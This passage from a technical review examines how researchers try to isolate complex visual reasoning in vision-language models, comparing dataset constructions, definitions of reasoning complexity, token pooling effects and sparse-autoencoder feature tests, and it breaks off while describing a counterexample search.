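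Du, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Good Visual Instructions?*, criticise the items in LLaVA-Instruct's reasoning subset as too simple. They observe that a model can easily answer one item once it has recognised a helmet, and that the subset concentrates on describing scenes. They chose their examples to show the advantages of their own dataset, ComVint, so the criticism doesn't establish how common overly simple items are. Three of them also checked a random sample from the subset and judged 90% of the instructions and 86% of the responses correct, but a correct item may not need reasoning.

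Their training experiments do show that the subsets affect a model differently. They fine-tuned the VLM MiniGPT-4 on each subset and tested it on MME, a benchmark that asks two questions about each image. On the perception part, the share of images with both answers right was 27% before fine-tuning, 10% after training on descriptions, and 41% after training on reasoning items. On the cognition part, the corresponding shares were 11%, 2%, and 16%. Because training on reasoning items also improved perception so much, it is hard to attribute the difference between the subsets to reasoning alone.

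The descriptions and reasoning items in LLaVA-Instruct use photographs from the same source and text written by the same model, but the individual photographs, questions and answers vary. The dataset has only 23,000 descriptions, so even if a researcher paired as many items as possible by image, at least 54,000 reasoning items would have no description of their own. LLaVA itself is a poor subject for this contrast because it learned a style of answering for each category from this data.

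### One image, two instructions

A researcher can remove the differences between photographs by giving the model the same image with different instructions. *CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with COCO photographs, using one caption request and two other queries. If the image comes first, pure insertion holds at the image tokens, because their states cannot depend on the instruction. Brain-imaging studies have no such guarantee. But the contrast can then find differences only at the text positions. If the instruction comes first, the states at the image tokens can differ as well.

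The instructions and the kind of answer still vary. *VisRes Bench* (2025), by contrast, keeps the answer format fixed. It presents the same four-option visual puzzles with two different prompts. One gives little guidance, while the other names the attribute to look at, such as colour or count, and, where relevant, the type of rule. Both prompts ask for a solution, so this is not a captioning contrast, but it may come closer to isolating rule-finding than a comparison with captions would.

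Another option is to ask for a description and an answer in a single response. The prompt in *VRIQ* (2026) asks the model to describe a puzzle, reason about it and then answer, with tags around each part. A researcher could compare activity between the parts without changing the image or the prompt. However, the question and options come before the description, so the model may start solving the puzzle while describing it, even though the prompt forbids this. While reasoning, it can also read its own description instead of using the image.

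### A hard question and its sub-questions

Captions often omit the details that a hard question depends on. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by linking hard questions to simpler ones about the same photograph. Its dataset, VQA-Introspect, pairs "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" with "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?"

The hard questions from VQA, an existing dataset of questions about images, were divided into perception and reasoning questions. A perception question requires recognising objects, properties, spatial relations, text or simple activities, or counting. It takes at most one step of reasoning and no general knowledge beyond the image. A reasoning question requires combining perception with prior knowledge or further reasoning.

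To find the reasoning questions, Selvaraju and colleagues wrote rules that discard perception questions by their wording. Discarding questions that start with "How many" removed 11% of VQA, and discarding those that contain "color" removed a similar share. About 18% of the questions passed all the rules. Crowd workers then checked these, and about 13% of VQA remained after the team dropped ambiguous questions. Three workers wrote sub-questions for each remaining question, producing about 239,000 sub-questions for 77,000 reasoning questions.

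Two checks support the pairing. Other workers judged 87.8% of the sub-questions to be about perception. Workers who saw only the sub-questions and their answers got 89.3% of the reasoning questions right by majority vote, compared with 52% when they had no visual information. The sub-questions and their answers therefore contain most of the visual information needed for the reasoning questions. Both kinds of question are also short, mostly between 4 and 10 words, and have short answers, so they match each other much more closely than a caption matches a question.

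The pairs still differ in more than reasoning. Knowing that yellow bananas are ripe is background knowledge, so the subtraction leaves in knowledge retrieval as well as any logical step. Selvaraju and colleagues found shared noun phrases between a main question and its sub-questions only 24% of the time, so a feature for a topic could separate the two sets. A feature for opening words could too, because the rules removed most questions that start with phrases such as "How many" or "Is there" from the reasoning side only.

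The division also classes some demanding questions as perception. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of how many round yellow objects are to the right of the smallest square object, which they consider arguably harder than the banana question. Many of Zhou's counting and spatial questions would count as perception under this division. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the sharp division as a simplification of what is really a continuum.

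This construction makes the most sense if the model reaches the hard answer by way of the easy ones. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a 2018 question-answering model unrelated to the language model of the same name. When it answered a reasoning question correctly, it got the linked sub-question wrong 28% of the time. In *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jang, Heo and colleagues (2025) adapted a more recent VLM, InstructBLIP, to use sub-answers and tested it on about 2,200 of the reasoning questions. Its accuracy was 85.1% without sub-questions, 89.5% with one correctly answered sub-question and 91.7% with all of them. The sub-answers helped, but the model answered most questions correctly without them. It may have worked out the sub-answers internally or relied on regularities in the data, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

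### Generated scenes

Researchers can match more in synthetic scenes than in photographs, because a program can place every object where they choose and compute the answers. Zhou's grid of coloured shapes is one such dataset. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) is closer to a captioning contrast because its tasks include scene description, along with visual search, counting and spatial relations. It uses synthetic 2D and 3D scenes and some real ones, and adapts one prompt template to each task.

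This control has drawbacks. A template's wording can reveal the task, as with Zhou's questions, and the captions are unusual. A full description of a few coloured shapes is almost a list of objects and positions, which is much of the information needed to count them. The description is therefore a closer baseline for a counting question but a poor example of how the model captions photographs. Generators can also change a single object to change the correct answer, producing the counterfactual pairs needed for activation patching.

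| Construction | Who writes the items | What stays fixed | What varies besides reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corpora, as in LLaVA-Instruct | A text-only model, from captions and boxes | Source of photographs, writing model | Image, question, length and style of answer |
| One image, two instructions | The researchers | Image, and image-token states if the image comes first | Instruction, answer length and format, relevant part of the image |
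| Question and sub-questions, as in VQA-Introspect | VQA's question writers, then crowd workers | Photograph, short answers, approximate question length | Opening words, topics, background knowledge |
| Generated scenes | A program, from the researchers' templates | Whatever the researchers choose to match | Template wording, and anything they leave unmatched |

### Five prompts for one picture

It is hard to change only the reasoning, even with full control over the image. For example, a vertical line might divide a picture into two halves, with three red circles on the left, one of them partly behind a blue square, and two red circles and a green triangle on the right. The prompts below go from captioning to a composite question, which the model can answer only by combining several visual judgments.

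| Prompt | Expected answer | What changes from the prompt above |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image. | A paragraph | (starting point) |
| Describe the red circles. | A sentence or two | One more word; one kind of object instead of the whole scene; shorter answer |
| How many red circles are in the left half? Answer with a number. | 3 | Question instead of command; nine more words; an explicit answer format; a single correct answer; a number instead of sentences; only the left half matters; the model has to count |
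| Are there three red circles in the left half? Answer yes or no. | Yes | Different opening words; yes or no instead of a number; a candidate number in the prompt; a check of the count against it; a 50% chance of guessing right |
| Are there more red circles in the left half than in the right half? Answer yes or no. | Yes | Five more words; no number in the prompt; both halves matter; two counts instead of one; five circles instead of three; a comparison between counts instead of a check against a given number |

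A researcher who subtracts "Describe the image" from the comparison of the two halves captures all of these changes together, except those that cancel out.

The two yes-or-no questions are the most closely matched neighbouring pair because they share the image, the answer format and the correct answer. But a component that is more active on the comparison might still be responding to the two extra circles. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model that overlooks the partly hidden circle will count two on each side and answer "no" even if it compares the numbers correctly.

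The researcher could equalise the counting by asking, "Are there three red circles in the left half and two in the right half?" The answer is still "yes", and the model still has to count all five circles. But it now has to check two counts and combine the results, which makes the control a composite question too.

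## What counts as complex visual reasoning

When the control is itself a composite question, whether the comparison still isolates reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. Researchers have at least five ways to decide that a question is complex:

- The dataset labels it as reasoning.
- A program that answers it has many steps.
- The model has to combine several judgments.
- It stays hard when a correct text description replaces the image.
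- The model answers it more accurately if it can think first.

Each definition misclassifies some questions, and they often disagree about the same one.

### The dataset's label

The easiest way to identify complex visual reasoning is to use a dataset's own labels. LLaVA-Instruct has a "complex reasoning" category, and CogVision labels the cognitive function a question should require. Zhou treats all seven task types in the grid dataset as reasoning, which suits the missing-tile puzzles, where the model has to work out a rule, but not "Is there an orange triangle in the scene?", which a model can answer by recognising one object.

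*VisRes Bench* classifies its tasks more carefully, using three levels based on the type of reasoning. In Level 1, the model picks the patch that fills a hole in a photograph, or the picture that matches a mostly covered scene. Level 2 has 3-by-3 grids of photographs with a rule about one attribute, and Level 3 has rules about several attributes at once. GPT-5 scored lowest on Level 1, although that level involves the least reasoning. It averaged 31.1% on Level 1, 49.8% on Level 2 and 34.4% on Level 3, compared with 25% for guessing. People averaged 90.4% on Level 1.

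Difficulty also varies when the rule stays the same. In the "uniform" puzzles of Level 2, all the pictures in a row share one value of an attribute. GPT-5 solved 96% of these puzzles when the attribute was colour, 61% when it was the number of objects and 22% when it was orientation. In a separate test on single attributes, it identified colour 97.6% of the time, number 94.2% and orientation only 49.6%. The orientation puzzles are probably hard because the model can't tell which way the objects face. Misperception explains the number puzzles less well, although one miscount in any picture could spoil an answer.

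### Steps in a program

Some synthetic datasets include a small program for every question, and the program's length can serve as a measure of the question's complexity. The program for "How many navy triangles are there?" might have three steps: select the navy objects, select the triangles among them, and count the result. A more complex question, "Are there more yellow squares than blue circles?", needs those three steps for each kind of object and then a comparison, or seven steps in total.

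Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, used program length as a proxy for the number of reasoning steps. They tested older models, including BLIP-2 with an 11-billion-parameter language model, on two synthetic datasets. On PTR, whose questions are about objects and their parts, accuracy generally fell as programs got longer. On CLEVR, the VLM's accuracy was roughly independent of program length. They suggest that even CLEVR's shorter questions may require abstract reasoning, and caution that program length may not match how complex people find a question.

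A VLM also doesn't have to follow the program. Selecting navy objects and selecting triangles are separate steps in the program, but the model may recognise a navy triangle in one step. Asking for a "small orange triangle" instead of an "orange triangle" adds a step to the program without adding much reasoning.

Missing-tile puzzles have the opposite problem. Once the rule is known, a program only has to find the corresponding tile and read its colour. These two steps leave out the main difficulty, finding the rule. A programmer could include a search for the rule, but then the length would depend on how many candidate rules the program tries.

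### Judgments that have to be combined

A third approach is to test whether a model can make each judgment separately and then ask a question that needs them all. Xu and colleagues did this with four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. They used 1,000 images for each of four component tasks:

- **Feature binding:** name the colour of an outlined shape among four to eight objects.
- **Numerosity:** decide which side of a divider has more dots. The total area of the dots sometimes points to the wrong side.
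- **Spatial relations:** decide whether one outlined object is left of, right of, above or below another.
- **Amodal completion:** choose the full form of a shape that is 25–65% hidden.

The composite question is which side of a divider has more red circles. Each side has 8 to 12 partly hidden shapes, all red or blue. The test images come in 100 pairs, and the two images in a pair have opposite answers. Between the two images, Xu and colleagues changed only which shapes are red and which are blue, keeping the positions, shapes and total number of each colour the same. They scored individual images and also counted the pairs in which the model got both images right, which they call pair-consistent accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages except those in the last column.

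| Model | Components, no thinking | Composite, no thinking | Composite, thinking | Both in pair right, no thinking | Both in pair right, thinking | Thinking runs that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 38 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.4 | 66.5 | 94.0 | 36.0 | 89.0 | 11 of 200 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.5 | 52.0 | 73.5 | 7.0 | 57.0 | 0 of 200 |
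| Gemma-4-12B | 87.2 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 84 of 200 |
| Average | 88.7 | 58.6 | 75.5 | 21.0 | 61.8 | 133 of 800 |

Without thinking, the models averaged 87.2–91.4% on the components, where guessing would give 31.3%. On the composite question they averaged 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The pair scores show that exchanging the colours usually did not change a model's answer. The two images in a pair have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. Gemma-4-E4B got 104 of 200 images right but got both images right in only 7 of the 100 pairs, so it got exactly one right in 90 pairs. Averaged over the four models, this happened in about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

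Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in combining the judgments. That is plausible, but the composite scenes are also more crowded, with 16 to 24 objects compared with at most eight in feature binding. The models identified only 73–81% of hidden shapes in the amodal completion task, so similar errors across a whole scene could give the wrong side the higher count even if the model combined its judgments correctly. A question about the same scenes that needs fewer judgments, such as which side has more red shapes, would help separate the two explanations.

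This definition correctly classifies the red-circle question as complex, but applying it requires deciding what counts as one judgment. "Is there an orange triangle?" combines colour and shape, so the question is composite if those count as two judgments. Xu and colleagues treat matching a colour to an object as a single component, and the models got it right 98.0–99.9% of the time.

The study's activation patching experiments, which swapped the image tokens, cover only the four components. Depending on the model and task, 18 to 75 image pairs met the conditions for inclusion, which included the model answering correctly for both images. For the composite question, the study used probes and shortened reasoning traces but no patching, so it doesn't identify a circuit for that question. Even for the components, replacing every image token at once can show the depth at which the information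 matters, but not which heads use it.

### Replacing the image with a description

Researchers can test whether the hard part of a question is seeing or reasoning by replacing the image with a correct text description. The hard part was probably seeing if the model then answers easily, and reasoning if it still fails.

In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning model fixed and varied the captioner. A text-only model with 8 billion parameters answered visual reasoning questions from captions by four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Its accuracy was 66.1% with the 3B captioner, 70.4% with the 7B, 75.1% with the 32B and 75.3% with the 72B. Better captions alone added nine points, so the questions tested perception as well as reasoning. Accuracy barely rose beyond the 32B captioner,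 which suggests that the remaining errors came mostly from the reasoning model or from details that captions leave out.

This definition correctly classifies, for example, a geometry problem from the benchmark MathVerse. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B these problems both with figures and as text. When answering directly, the model got 54.1% right with the figure and 49.5% from the text. Removing the need to read the figure did not make the problems easier, so most of the difficulty came from something else.

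The patch-matching task in *VisRes Bench* shows where the definition fails. Which of four similar patches continues the texture of a ceiling is hard to convey in words, so a model given only a description would do badly, but that wouldn't make the task complex reasoning. A description can also leave too little to work out, as it would in the red-circle question if it stated that there are five red circles on the left and four on the right.

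Nagar and colleagues gave language models a complete list of the objects in each scene. These models were about 18 points more accurate on PTR and 6–7 points more accurate on CLEVR than VLMs built on the same language models. But text can also make a question harder. On CLEVR counting questions, the Flan-T5 language models did better with the image. Counting from a list and counting in a picture are different tasks, so success or failure with text doesn't always carry over to the image.

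### Whether thinking helps

Many recent VLMs can write out a reasoning trace before they answer, so a fifth measurement is the difference in accuracy with thinking on and off. The red-circle question is clearly complex by this definition, because thinking raised average pair-consistent accuracy from 21.0% to 61.8% and raised every model's score.

However, whether the question counts as complex for Gemma-4-12B depends on the score. Thinking raised the model's pair-consistent accuracy from 15% to 34% but lowered its accuracy on individual images from 57.5% to 54.5%. The length limit may have caused the drop, though Xu and colleagues leave this open. In 84 of its 200 thinking runs, the model reached the limit without giving an answer. If all of those counted as wrong, it was right in 109 of the 116 runs it finished (94%), but those runs may have been on easier images.

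Thinking may also raise a model's accuracy without improving its reasoning. The thinking trace comes after the image, so it can't change the states at the image tokens. Since Qwen3.5-9B reached 94% with thinking, those states must have contained most of the information it needed. But the model may have used the trace to inspect the shapes one at a time, which is closer to careful looking than to inference.

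Xu and colleagues also tracked when the answer became available during thinking. They trained probes at five points in the trace, and also cut the trace short at each point and made the model choose a side. Before thinking, neither method was consistently accurate. By the last thinking token, both were highly accurate for all four models, and the models could often choose correctly well before they stopped thinking on their own.

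They then trained a small detector to stop the trace once the model was likely to answer correctly. On the general benchmark MMStar, this cut the average trace from 1,650 tokens to 345 and raised accuracy by 3.1 points. On RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs, it cut the trace by 74.5% and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Part of the gain came from questions where the full trace never finished, so the model would have given no answer. On MMStar, stopping early gave Qwen3.5-4B 96 more correct answers on these questions, but 95 fewer on questions where the full trace did finish. Its average trace fell from 2,041 tokens to 255 with almost no change in accuracy. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

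Ding and colleagues compared how much Qwen3-VL-8B benefits from thinking and from a sharper image. They gave it either more image tokens or a chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out before the answer.

| Dataset | What it asks about | Default (%) | More image tokens (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Small objects in large images | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| MathVerse | Geometry | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 |
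| DynaMath | Mathematics with figures | 39.8 | 42.2 | 70.6 |
| VLMs-are-Biased | Counts in edited pictures | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Thinking helped with mathematics and a sharper image helped with small objects, as one would hope from a test of reasoning. But the chain-of-thought condition used a vote over five sampled answers, so some of its advantage may come from voting. The benefit of thinking also depends on how well the model does it. In Nagar and colleagues' tests, thinking helped only the largest text model, and only slightly. Smaller models did worse with it, so no questions would count as complex for them under this definition.

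### Seeing, thinking and using

VLMs-are-Biased contains edited pictures like the three-legged ostrich, where a model may detect the extra leg and still answer "two". The low scores on this dataset therefore don't fit a simple division between seeing and reasoning.

Ding and colleagues measure this without access to the model's weights. They ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question, which tests seeing. They then ask the same question with a human-written text in place of the image, which tests thinking. From these results, each answer falls into one of five groups:

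| Outcome | Boxes right? | Answer from text right? | Answer from image right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Right without seeing | No | Any | Yes |
| Seeing error | No | Any | No |
| Thinking error | Yes | No | No |
| Seen but not used | Yes | Yes | No |

They also measure use directly, with pairs of original and edited pictures. Among pairs where the model drew a different number of boxes for the two pictures, they count how often its answer also changed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this rate was 10.9% on VLMs-are-Biased and 92.2% on BEAF, where the question is whether an object is present and the edit removes one. Chain of thought raised the rate on VLMs-are-Biased only to 13.6%, while putting the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question raised it to 60.9%.

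A more common control, replacing the picture with a plain grey one, would have missed this problem. It changed 94.6% of the answers on VLMs-are-Biased because the model does rely heavily on the image, but largely to recognise the animal or object and recall the usual count. The model gave that count for 75.9% of the edited items with the image and 16.6% without any image.

Ding and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on this dataset to a failure to use visual information, but their own breakdown is more mixed. At the lowest setting, 69.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were seeing errors and 26.5% were "seen but not used" errors. None were thinking errors, which is unsurprising because the text that replaced the image stated the count.

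The box test can also underestimate how much a model sees. InternVL3.5-8B, the other main model in the study, drew a correct box for only 0.5% of the V* questions but answered 52.9% of them correctly, compared with 35.1% without an image, so it must have seen more than its boxes showed. Drawing boxes is partly a separate skill from seeing, and a classification that relies on it will mislabel some thinking errors as seeing errors.

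### Looking for the division inside the network

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for the same division in a model's layers. Their "Frankenstein-style" approach takes models apart and joins layers from different ones. They studied three families of models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out what changes when reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, follows fine-tuning on examples.

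One study used three scores. The vision score counts questions that the model gets right with the image and wrong with a black square. The vision-to-reasoning score counts mathematical questions that it gets right both with the image and with a text description plus a black square. The reasoning score is its accuracy on text-only mathematics. Average benchmark accuracy rose at each training stage, but these scores did not always rise with it. In the OpenMMReasoner family, the vision score rose from 38 to 47 after fine-tuning, then fell to 42 after reinforcement learning. The reasoning score rose from 63 to 78 after fine-tuning and stayed there after reinforcement learning, while the vision-to-reasoning score rose from 46 to 55 and then to 61.

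A weakness of the vision score is that it falls when a model gets better at guessing answers without the image, even if its visual ability hasn't changed.

To find the layers used for vision, Li and colleagues swapped the image tokens' states between two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects, and recorded the layers where the swap changed the answer. To find the layers used for reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Vision depended mainly on the early and middle thirds of the decoder, and reasoning mainly on the last third. However, the layers that matter for mathematics in text may differ from those that matter for reasoning about a picture. Skipping a late layer might also damage any long answer, including a caption.

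They then copied the middle and late layers from each reinforcement-trained model into its fine-tuned predecessor. This raised the vision-to-reasoning score by 3–5 points and the reasoning score by 1–4 points in all three families, which supports the idea that the improvement comes from these layers. But in the MMR1 family, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score by 19 points, to well above that of the reinforcement-trained model, which would be unexpected if the layers had cleanly separate roles.

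Their last test repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. They conclude that training the late layers is necessary for the improvement. However, the reasoning score rose from 26 to 34 whether or not the late layers were frozen. The vision-to-reasoning score rose from 21 to 29 without freezing, and to 27 with the late layers frozen. These small differences are weak evidence that the late layers are necessary.

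### Why recoverable error depends on the model

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, propose a measure called PARA, which estimates how many of a particular model's wrong answers would be fixed by better perception and how many by better reasoning.

To test perception, a stronger model describes the image without knowing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. To test reasoning, the roles are reversed. The original model describes the image without knowing the question, and the stronger model answers from that description. An error counts as recovered by reasoning only if the stronger model can also answer correctly from the image. If F is the set of the model's errors on a benchmark, P the errors that better perception fixes and R the errors that better reasoning fixes, then

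perceptual headroom = |P| / |F|

reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

The method assumes that a model's description contains most of what it sees. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's accuracy from the image with its accuracy from its own description. The average drop was only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. They then measured both kinds of headroom for four models on 17 benchmarks, using 200 questions from each and two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of the benchmarks show how much the results vary:

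| Model | MME, perceptual | MME, reasoning | MathVista, perceptual | MathVista, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55% | 70% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38% | 47% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 55% | 53% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 51% | 18% | 9% |

On MME, better reasoning fixed more errors than better perception for the Qwen models, but better perception fixed far more for Gemma-3-27B. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better perception fixed more errors for all four models. Tu and colleagues had similarly examined an older model's mistakes on MathVista and attributed 51.3% of them to perception, such as misreading a curve or a stem-and-leaf plot.

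These percentages describe a model and a benchmark together, not individual questions. A question that Gemma-3-27B answers correctly isn't in its F, but the same question is in Qwen3-VL-2B's F if that model gets it wrong. Whether a better description then fixes the error depends on how well Qwen3-VL-2B reasons. The result also depends on which stronger models the researchers choose. A researcher therefore can't sort questions into "perception questions" and "reasoning questions" with one model and use the same lists for another.

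The two kinds of headroom overlap. For Qwen3-VL-2B on MME, the published ratios imply that about 74% of errors were recoverable in at least one way. The separate rates, 55% and 70%, add up to 125%, so about 51% of errors were recoverable in both ways and can't be attributed to perception or reasoning alone. On MathVista, by the same calculation, neither method fixed about three quarters of the model's errors. This may be partly because the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer.

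Comparing the two numbers also favours perception, because the original model gets up to four chances to recover through better perception (two descriptions, each with or without the image), while the stronger models get one chance each. Some errors might disappear just because the model tries again with a different prompt, and a control with an irrelevant description would show how many. The samples can also be small. Qwen3-VL-4B answers about 92% of ScienceQA correctly, so 200 questions would leave about 17 errors, and each one would shift the result by six percentage points.

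### The seven task types of the grid dataset

Zhou's task types rank very differently depending on the definition. The step counts below are for a program that can select objects by colour or shape, count them, read their properties and compare results.

| Task type | Example | Steps | What the model has to combine | Work left after a full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there an orange triangle? | 3 | Colour and shape | Finding one entry |
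| Counting | How many navy triangles are there? | 3 | Colour, shape and number | Counting entries |
| Spatial | Is the red circle to the left of the blue square? | 5 | Two objects and their positions | Comparing two positions |
| Comparison | Are there more yellow squares than blue circles? | 7 | Two counts | Counting twice and comparing |
| Global | Are all objects the same colour? | 2 | One property of every object | Checking every entry |
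| Attribute logic | Is every triangle either yellow or teal? | 3 | Shape, colour and an either-or condition | Checking the triangles |
| Pattern | What colour should fill the top-middle position? | 2, if the rule is known | Eight tiles and a rule | Finding the rule |

The dataset labels all seven question types as reasoning. By program length, comparison questions are the most complex and pattern questions are among the simplest. If a description replaces the image, pattern questions probably become more complex than comparison questions, because the model still has to find the pattern's rule. Existence questions need the least work with a description. In Nagar and colleagues' tests on CLEVR, they were among the questions where text had the largest advantage over the image.

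A question that requires complex reasoning isn't necessarily difficult. A pattern in which each row repeats one colour resembles the uniform-colour puzzles that GPT-5 solved 96% of the time. Asking whether an object is present in a crowded scene may be harder for a model that perceives images poorly. Zhou's difficulty levels mix perception with reasoning, because extra distracting objects make the scene harder to perceive while extra conditions add reasoning steps. Comparing hard questions with easy ones would therefore not isolate reasoning.

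The fifth definition can't be applied to Zhou's results, because the prompt told the model to answer with the option letter only. Running each task type with thinking on and off would show which types meet the definition, but only for the model tested. Comparing yellow squares and blue circles would count as complex for a weaker VLM that needs to count the shapes one by one, but not for a VLM that gets the answer right without thinking, because thinking can't improve its answer.

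Comparing all seven types with captioning would mix questions that require finding a rule with ones that require several counts and ones that require little more than naming an object. A caption of a picture with an orange triangle would probably mention the triangle anyway. Features for finding a rule would be active in only about a seventh of the examples.

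## Differences in wording, answer length and format

The prompts for captioning and for even a single type of complex question have to be worded differently, and the answers usually differ in length and format too. Zhou treats syntax as a nuisance that lies in directions perpendicular to the ones the model uses for reasoning. Even if that is right, contrasting the two sets of examples does not favour the reasoning directions, because wording also separates the sets very well.

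### What else can score highly

A study might compare the prompts "Describe the image." and "Are there more red circles in the left half than in the right half? Answer yes or no." Some components will be more active on the question because they respond to the instruction "Answer yes or no". Others may be more active because the answer will be one word long, or because they raise the logits of "yes" and "no". If the model thinks before answering, features for words like "first", "wait" and "therefore" will also be more active, because captions rarely contain them.

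Either the caption or the reasoning output can be longer. Zhou's model had to answer with an option letter, so a caption would be much longer than its answer, and contrasting the two would favour components that prepare a short reply. With thinking on, the reasoning output is usually longer, so the contrast would favour components that prepare a long reply.

Ablation eliminates some of these false candidates, but not all. If a researcher removes a head that raises the logits of the option letters, the model may stop giving valid answers, and the head will look essential to reasoning. The model does need the head for this task, but it would also need it to pick the colour of a bus from four lettered options, because both tasks require a letter as the answer.

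### Averages and maxima over tokens

A feature has a separate strength on every token, so researchers must combine these strengths into one number per example before comparing two sets of examples. They usually take the mean or the maximum, and length affects the two differently. The table shows the expected score of a feature that has strength 1 when active and 0 otherwise.

| When the feature is active | Score | 10-token answer | 200-token answer |
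|---|---|---|---|
| On exactly one token | Mean | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| On exactly one token | Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| On a random 1% of tokens | Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| On a random 1% of tokens | Maximum | 0.10 | 0.87 |

If a feature activates only once in a long text, averaging over the text dilutes that activation. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a longer text gives the feature more chances to activate, so a feature unrelated to reasoning can score almost nine times as high on the longer answers.

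Image tokens complicate the mean further. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on every text token and 0 on every image token. In a prompt with 256 image tokens, its mean strength is 0.02 if the instruction has 5 tokens and 0.07 if it has 20. The longer instruction appears to activate the feature almost four times as strongly, although the feature's strength on each text token is the same.

Averaging can also discard information that the model needs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied this in robot-control models. One model, π0.5, plans its movements with 50 action tokens, and averaging the SAE's input over these tokens cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE accounted for more than 95% of the variance. They found that the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In another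 model, SmolVLA, averaging made little difference. Zhou's SAE also learned from pooled states, so a good fit to those states would not show that the pooling was harmless.

A researcher can avoid pooling by reading the model's state only at the last token of the prompt. However, the model is about to produce the first word of its answer at that point, so the state may carry a lot of information about the answer's expected length and format.

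### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often a contrast selects features for wording instead of reasoning. (This is a different team from Ma, Mei and Sala, who studied how features combine.) They used only text, although two of their six models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, can also take images. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

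- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on non-reasoning text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style without changing the logic.

A contrast tests only the first criterion. To find candidates, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 pieces of general web text, all cut to at most 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from one of two datasets, either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. Ma and colleagues took each feature's maximum activation over each text, calculated the selectivity score that Zhou used, and kept the 100 highest-scoring features. Cutting the texts limits the advantage that using the maximum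 gives to long ones.

The choice of reasoning dataset had a large effect on which features were selected. In the Gemma-3 models, the two lists of 100 features had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the model and layer. If both lists had consisted mainly of features for reasoning in general, they should have overlapped more.

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the text, and used whichever had the strongest effect. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, counting 0.8 or more as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small.

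The inserted tokens had at least a small effect on 45–90% of candidates in the 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset. Including eight further configurations, which used other models or other selection scores, widened the range to 43–96%. The table combines the layers and datasets for each model, so it can count a feature more than once. It leaves out the two configurations that used other selection scores.

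| Model | Candidates | Large effect | Medium or small effect | No clear effect | Tested further | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 600 | 224 | 178 | 198 | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 319 | 179 | 102 | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 71 | 65 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 63 | 87 | 50 | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 12 | 67 | 99 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 3 | 96 | 101 | 40 | 0 |

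Many of these effects were small. In the first three models, which are the main ones, 44% of candidates showed a large effect, but hardly any did in the Gemma-2 models. Inserted tokens also didn't always reproduce a feature's full response to reasoning. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, with mathematics as the reasoning dataset, the tokens raised the average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But they raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

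### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran another test on 248 of the 364 candidates that showed no clear effect in the three main models, taking up to 20 per configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the texts on which a feature was most active and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning in ways that should not.

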